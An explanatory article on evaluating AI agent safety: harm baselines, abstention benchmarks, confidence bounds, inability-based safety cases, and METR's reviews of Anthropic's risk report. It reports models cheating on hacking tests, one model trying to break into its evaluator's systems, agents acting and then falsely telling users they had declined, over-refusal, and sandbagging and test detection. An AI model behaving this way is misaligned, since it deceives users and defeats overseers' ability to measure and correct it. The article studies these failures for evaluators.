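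The uncensored version of Qwen can serve as an unrestrained agent. It completed 90.2% of the permitted tasks, so a model of that size can do nearly all of them, and the ordinary version's 37.1% mostly reflects reluctance. If we dilute the uncensored model until it completes 37.1%, it should act unsafely in about 14% of the disguised harmful tasks. The ordinary version did so in only 2.6%, so it was also selecting which tasks to avoid.

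SmolLM3-3B, a much smaller model, fails the same comparison. Given how little it completes, dilution predicts unsafe behaviour in less than 2% of disguised harmful tasks, but it behaved unsafely in 21.3%. Its safety score of 78.7% is therefore poor for a model with so little skill.

Small differences in these scores may not be reliable. The automatic safety scores were within one point of human scores in 96.7% of comparisons, but on a scale of 0 to 3 with a pass mark of 2, a one-point difference can turn a pass into a failure.

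### Testing whether an agent knows when to stop

An agent can cause harm by carrying out a legitimate request too early. A user might ask it to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one. If the agent cancels first and then finds no seat, the user has no flight.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is sound and the other has a single difference that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagree. The agent has to complete the sound task and explicitly refuse or ask for clarification on the other. *Paired accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both right.

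An agent that always acts gets the second task wrong, and one that always refuses gets the first wrong, so both score zero on this measure. An agent that ignores the task and acts with probability q gets both right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

Liu and colleagues also report the *conditioned abstention rate*, which is how often the agent correctly abstains, counting only pairs where it completed the sound task. This leaves out pairs where the agent may have lacked the skill to act. The table compares three of the 17 models with idealised reference agents.

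| Agent | Acts correctly | Abstains correctly | Paired accuracy | Conditioned abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 43.4% |
| Always acts | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always refuses | 0% | 100% | 0% | undefined |
| Does nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| Refuses 99% at random | 1% | 99% | 1% | 99% |

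The top two models have almost the same paired accuracy for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro completes more of the sound tasks, while Opus 4.7 is better at holding back on tasks it could otherwise do. In the last row, an agent that refuses almost everything scores 99% on conditioned abstention, based on the very few sound tasks it completes. The rate is therefore useful only alongside the share of sound tasks completed.

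Liu and colleagues found little connection between completing tasks and abstaining correctly. If anything, a model that completed the sound task in a pair was slightly less likely to abstain correctly on the other. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of failures to abstain came after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent.

The benchmark also separates what agents did from what they told the user. Across all the tasks where they should have abstained, the results were:

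- 59.9% abstained correctly
- 17.8% did not take the harmful action but never refused or asked a question
- 19.7% went ahead
- 2.6% took the action and then told the user that they had declined

A count of harmful actions would not distinguish the first two groups. The second group includes agents that stopped partway, which is weak evidence of caution. Kimi K2.5 stopped partway in 37.6% of its runs.

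A count of completed harms would miss still more. In one task, three models tried to send a $5,000,000 bank transfer that they should have questioned. The transfer failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

Even a refusal may not reflect judgement if the agent never investigated the case. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires *investigated non-action*. In 175 of its 656 cases, the agent should change nothing, but it passes only if it first makes the checks that show why. A do-nothing agent would fail all 175, although one passed the airline refund tasks in τ-bench.

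Two agents did much worse when they had to investigate for themselves and then hold back than when they only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead. GLM-5.2, running in the ZCode software, was right in 97.7% of the judgment cases but succeeded in only 34.3% of the cases that required investigation. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, also scored 97.7% on judgment and succeeded in 63.4% of the investigation cases.

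The main risk with such tests is that the designers may require a check that a sensible agent would not need. Lin and colleagues reduce this risk by letting the agent get the same evidence in different ways, but they still decide which facts it must establish.

### Counting opportunities when nothing went wrong

A test may end with no harm at all. Suppose an agent does no harm in 300 episodes, and each episode has the same independent chance of harm, u. The probability of seeing no harm is (1 − u)^300. We can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of u that would make this probability smaller than 5%. For n trials without harm, the highest remaining value is:

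upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 episodes, the bound is 1.0%. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of episodes, gives nearly the same answer when that number is large.

This calculation assumes that every episode tests the agent's choices. If the agent reached an opportunity to act unsafely in only 12 episodes, the other 288 contain no information about what it would have chosen. Using only those 12 episodes, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe choices is 22%.

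| Trials without an unsafe choice | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 0 | 100% |

Both bounds are correct, but the 1% bound applies to harm per episode when the same agent runs under the same conditions, while the 22% bound applies to unsafe choices per opportunity. The 22% bound matters more if the agent is about to improve, because a version that reached an opportunity in every episode could do harm in up to 22% of episodes without contradicting the test.

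When we bound the unsafe share of an agent's relevant actions, n should count only those actions. If our agent took only 3 such actions across its 12 opportunities, the bound rises to 63%. If it took none, the bound is 100% because the test has provided no evidence about its choices. This doesn't mean that the agent is dangerous.

Bringing the bound down to 1% takes 299 opportunities. An agent that reaches an opportunity once every 25 episodes would need about 7,500 episodes to collect that many. Starting the agent at the moment of decision, as PhoneSafety does, takes far fewer episodes.

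The bound is too low when the trials are not independent. If the 12 opportunities came from three tasks run four times each, and the agent behaved almost identically each time, the effective number of trials is closer to three. The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. Harder decisions, or hazards that the evaluators did not think to label, could produce a much higher rate.

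### A short reporting procedure

Evaluators can combine these methods by running four reference agents on the same tasks as the agents they are assessing. Each reference agent can reveal a different fault in the test.

| Reference agent | Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | It scores close to the real agents | The score gives credit for inactivity |
| Always-refusing | It scores close to the real agents | The score gives credit for indiscriminate refusal |
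| Random | It behaves much like the do-nothing agent | Most of the available actions have no effect |
| Unrestrained | It does little harm | The tasks offer few chances or reasons to do harm |

Safety Gym includes a four-legged robot designed so that random actions should move it around without making it fall over.

The unrestrained agent is usually the hardest to obtain. In a game, it can be an agent trained only to score points. For a language model, it can be a version of the same model with less training to refuse, but outsiders often can't get one. A different model of similar skill is a weaker substitute, because the two may differ in more than restraint.

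1. Before running anything, fix the available actions and the step limit. Define what counts as an opportunity, and decide how to score refusals, invalid outputs and unfinished runs.
2. Run the four reference agents under the same rules as the real ones. If one of the warning signs appears, correct the tasks or the score before comparing real agents.
3. For every agent, publish the reward and harm together with the number of opportunities reached, safe actions, unsafe actions and capability failures.
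4. Give each risky task a harmless twin that takes the same steps. Publish how often each agent completed the twin and also made the safe choice on the risky task.
5. Compare each agent's harm with the diluted unrestrained agent, separately for each task and each kind of harm. Include the uncertainty from having a limited number of tasks and training runs.
6. If an agent did no harm, publish the 95% upper bound based on its relevant actions, next to the bound based on all episodes.

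## What can safety through inability justify?

According to the *inability argument*, if a system cannot cause a given harm, that harm is no reason to withhold deployment, whether or not the system is cautious. A low harm score doesn't establish this inability. Agent B, in the earlier example, caused only 4.2 harms per 100 episodes, but even one shows that it can cause harm. Evaluators have to show that the system would be unable to cause the harm even if it or its user were trying to.

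### The argument and its premises

Inability is one of several arguments that can appear in a *safety case*, a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) borrow the format from other industries and apply it to AI catastrophes. They compare the AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber is an infant in an inability argument, is in jail in a *control* argument, and does not steal in a *trustworthiness* argument. A *deference* argument relies on the word of a credible adviser, such as the head of the security service.

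To make an inability argument, evaluators list the ways the system or its users could cause the harm. Some of these are too dangerous to test directly, so the evaluators design safe *proxy tasks*, chosen so that a system that fails them could not do the dangerous task either. For example, an AI system might make money online and copy itself across the internet until it had substantial resources. One proxy task for this is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The evaluators then train the system to do the proxy tasks and check whether it still fails.

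Clymer and colleagues list several premises, which come down to three:

- **Coverage:** a system that fails the tests could not cause the harm, and the evaluators are about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the system are.
- **Elicitation:** the evaluators brought out the best performance the system is capable of before treating its score as a limit.
- **Stability:** the system, its tools and its users stay as they were in the test, or change too little to matter.

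One success on a dangerous task shows that a system can do it. A failure shows inability only if all three premises hold.

The conclusion also covers only the harms the evaluators tested for. A model that can't help build a weapon may still delete a customer's files. The SafeLife agents that couldn't find the exit still disrupted the patterns around them.

### When the test causes the low score

A broken tool undermines coverage, because a capable system would fail too. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an example. AISI had accidentally misconfigured a hacking test so that nobody could solve it. The model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. Its failure on the test was not evidence of inability, and its attempt to get into those systems suggested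 considerable skill.

No prompt would have produced a pass on that test. Evaluators can catch such faults by having a person or a script complete each task with the same tools before any model tries it. They can also give the model an easy, harmless task that uses those tools. If the model fails that too, the set-up may be at fault.

The elicitation premise, that the evaluation drew out the model's full ability, fails if the prompt is weak. Evaluators can try better prompts, allow more time, or add software that helps the model plan and use tools. The number of attempts also matters. If a model has a 5% chance of success per attempt, an evaluator who allows one attempt will see it fail 95% of the time. A user who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success.

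Clymer and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations of the task as the gold standard. If the model still fails after this training, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task, at least by the demonstrated method. But it might succeed by another method, or the training may have used too few examples. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence of inability, because reinforcement learning strengthens successful behaviour without directly encouraging the model to search for it intelligently.

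Evaluators also shouldn't mistake refusal for inability. For example, the ordinary version of Qwen3.8-27B completed far fewer of the alarming but permitted tasks than its uncensored version.

An unfamiliar interface mainly threatens the stability of a safety result, because a user can connect the same model to a different interface. A mismatch between model and interface may explain AutoGLM's missing taps on PhoneSafety. Evaluators can let a model practise with the interface, correct consistent errors in where it taps, or present the same task in a format it handles well.

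If the developer will deploy the model only with the awkward interface, the low score may accurately predict how the model will behave in deployment. But the developer is then relying on nobody improving the interface, so this is closer to a control argument than an inability argument.

Cheating can distort scores in the other direction. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests, for instance by searching the internet for solutions. If evaluators miss a successful cheat, they will overestimate the model's ability, which is the safer mistake when testing whether a model is dangerous. If they mark the run as a failure, they may underestimate its ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task within the rules. As with invalid outputs, evaluators can publish one score that counts these runs as successes and another that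 counts them as failures.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a safety argument that depends heavily on inability. It assesses the risk of catastrophe from *misalignment*, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. It also argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several other kinds of misalignment. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, has reviewed the argument.

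*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

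Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions.

METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion without accepting much of the support for it. METR's main reason for thinking the risk low would no longer apply to a more capable model, even one with the same safeguards and alignment training.

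In an earlier review in March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. As with any harm count, that record is reassuring only to the extent that the model had chances to cause harm.

### How long an inability claim lasts

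A released model doesn't become more capable unless somebody trains it further or gives it better tools. Its successor is usually more capable, so the developer has to make the inability argument again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

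The faster AI progresses, the sooner the test's conclusion becomes false. METR measures capability partly by *time horizon*, the human working time needed for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55 hours) for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview tested in March 2026.

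Suppose that a particular harm requires a project of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. If the horizon doubles every d months, the time until new models reach that length is:

months left = d × log₂(160 / current horizon)

METR's original research found a doubling time of seven months. The table also shows a doubling time half as long, as a simple way to represent faster progress.

| Horizon at the time of the test | Months left, doubling every 7 months | Months left, doubling every 3.5 months |
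|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 30 | 15 |
| 16 hours | 23 | 12 |
| 55 hours | 11 | 5 |

The estimates range from five months to two and a half years, largely because it is uncertain what the model could do on the day of the test. The threshold is uncertain too. For a catastrophe, a 5% chance of success may be unacceptable, and models would reach that before they reached 50%. But some harms require materials or access that a model can't get just by working on longer tasks.

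Good upper limits on capability are also becoming harder to obtain. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

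Forecasts based on a trend can fail if progress speeds up or jumps. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capabilities with scale among the limitations of its own risk assessment. A developer may also pass a warning threshold before noticing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

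### Models that might be holding back

The elicitation premise also fails if a model deliberately performs below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AISI reported in December 2025 that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that there was not yet evidence of models attempting it spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI system to review the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

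A model that can recognise a test could hold back only during tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

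AISI's 96% figure comes from tests of model behaviour, so it is most directly relevant to trustworthiness arguments. A model can also suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Still, a low capability score is weaker evidence of inability when the model could have recognised the test and might have had a reason to fail.

A failed test is weaker evidence of inability if the model might be holding back. Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 50% chance that a model can do a dangerous task, and that a capable model fails the test 5% of the time when it tries, while an incapable one always fails. If a capable model always tries, a failure lowers the chance that the model is capable to about 5%. If a capable model has a 10% chance of holding back, a failure lowers it only to about 13%, and with a 30% chance of holding back, to about 25%.

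Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely current models are to hold back during a test. Repeating the test may not help, because a model that holds back once may do so every time. Fine-tuning on demonstrations can help, but Clymer and colleagues warn that a sufficiently advanced system might resist the fine-tuning.

### How much weight inability can bear

The inability argument's greatest strength is that it doesn't depend on a model's motives. Even a model with bad aims cannot cause a catastrophe beyond its abilities. Clymer and colleagues rate capability tests as strong on practicality and on the maximum confidence they can provide. The second rating means that the tests could reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level without any other argument. Showing that a capable model isn't just pretending to behave well would probably require fundamental advances in research. In METR's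 October review, limited capability likewise persuaded the reviewers more than the evidence about alignment did.

But Clymer and colleagues rate the same tests as weak on scalability. They expect that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would also have some of the dangerous capabilities, such as making enough money online to keep copying itself. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability, but that inability is unlikely to remain their main focus. In September 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to bound risk confidently even over a period of months.

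These positions are compatible because the strength of the argument depends on the *margin of safety*, the gap between what a system can do and what the harm requires. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its margin was so large that modest errors in testing hardly mattered. METR could not measure Mythos 5's margin for automated AI research with its hardest tasks, so METR's conclusion was partly a forecast. Inability may still be the best argument available in such a case, but it no longer gives the confidence that makes it attractive when the margin is large.

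Developers also need another argument ready before the inability argument stops applying. Control is the natural next argument, but it depends partly on people being able to monitor what the system does. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

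### When to test again

Developers should repeat the test when a change could make one of the premises false:

- They train the model further or replace it with a new version.
- The model gets new tools, permissions or supporting software.
- More people gain access, or existing users gain the ability to modify the model.
- Someone finds a prompt or training method that raises the scores of similar models.
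- The model begins to pass easier versions of the dangerous task.

If evaluators test easier versions of a task from the start, a model's success on them gives the earliest warning that it may become able to do the full task. A model that fails only the full task may be one improvement away from passing it, while one that also fails every component has a larger safety margin.

Retesting is useful only if the developer can act on the result. A company can withdraw a model that it keeps on its own servers. Once it publishes the model's weights, anyone can run and retrain the model, and the company can't take the weights back. The original inability claim then has to hold despite every later improvement in tools and training methods.

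Developers should also retest on a fixed schedule, in case they miss a change. Clymer and colleagues recommend that a safety case cover a limited period and that regulators require a new assessment to extend it. In a June progress report, METR (2026) favours periodically assessing a whole company over assessing a single model at its public release. Periodic assessments can also cover models that staff already use internally, for which a test at release would come too late.

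Developers should base their retesting schedule on the pessimistic estimate of how long the claim will last. In the table's worst case, new models reach the dangerous level after about five months, so a developer who retested every six months would find out too late.
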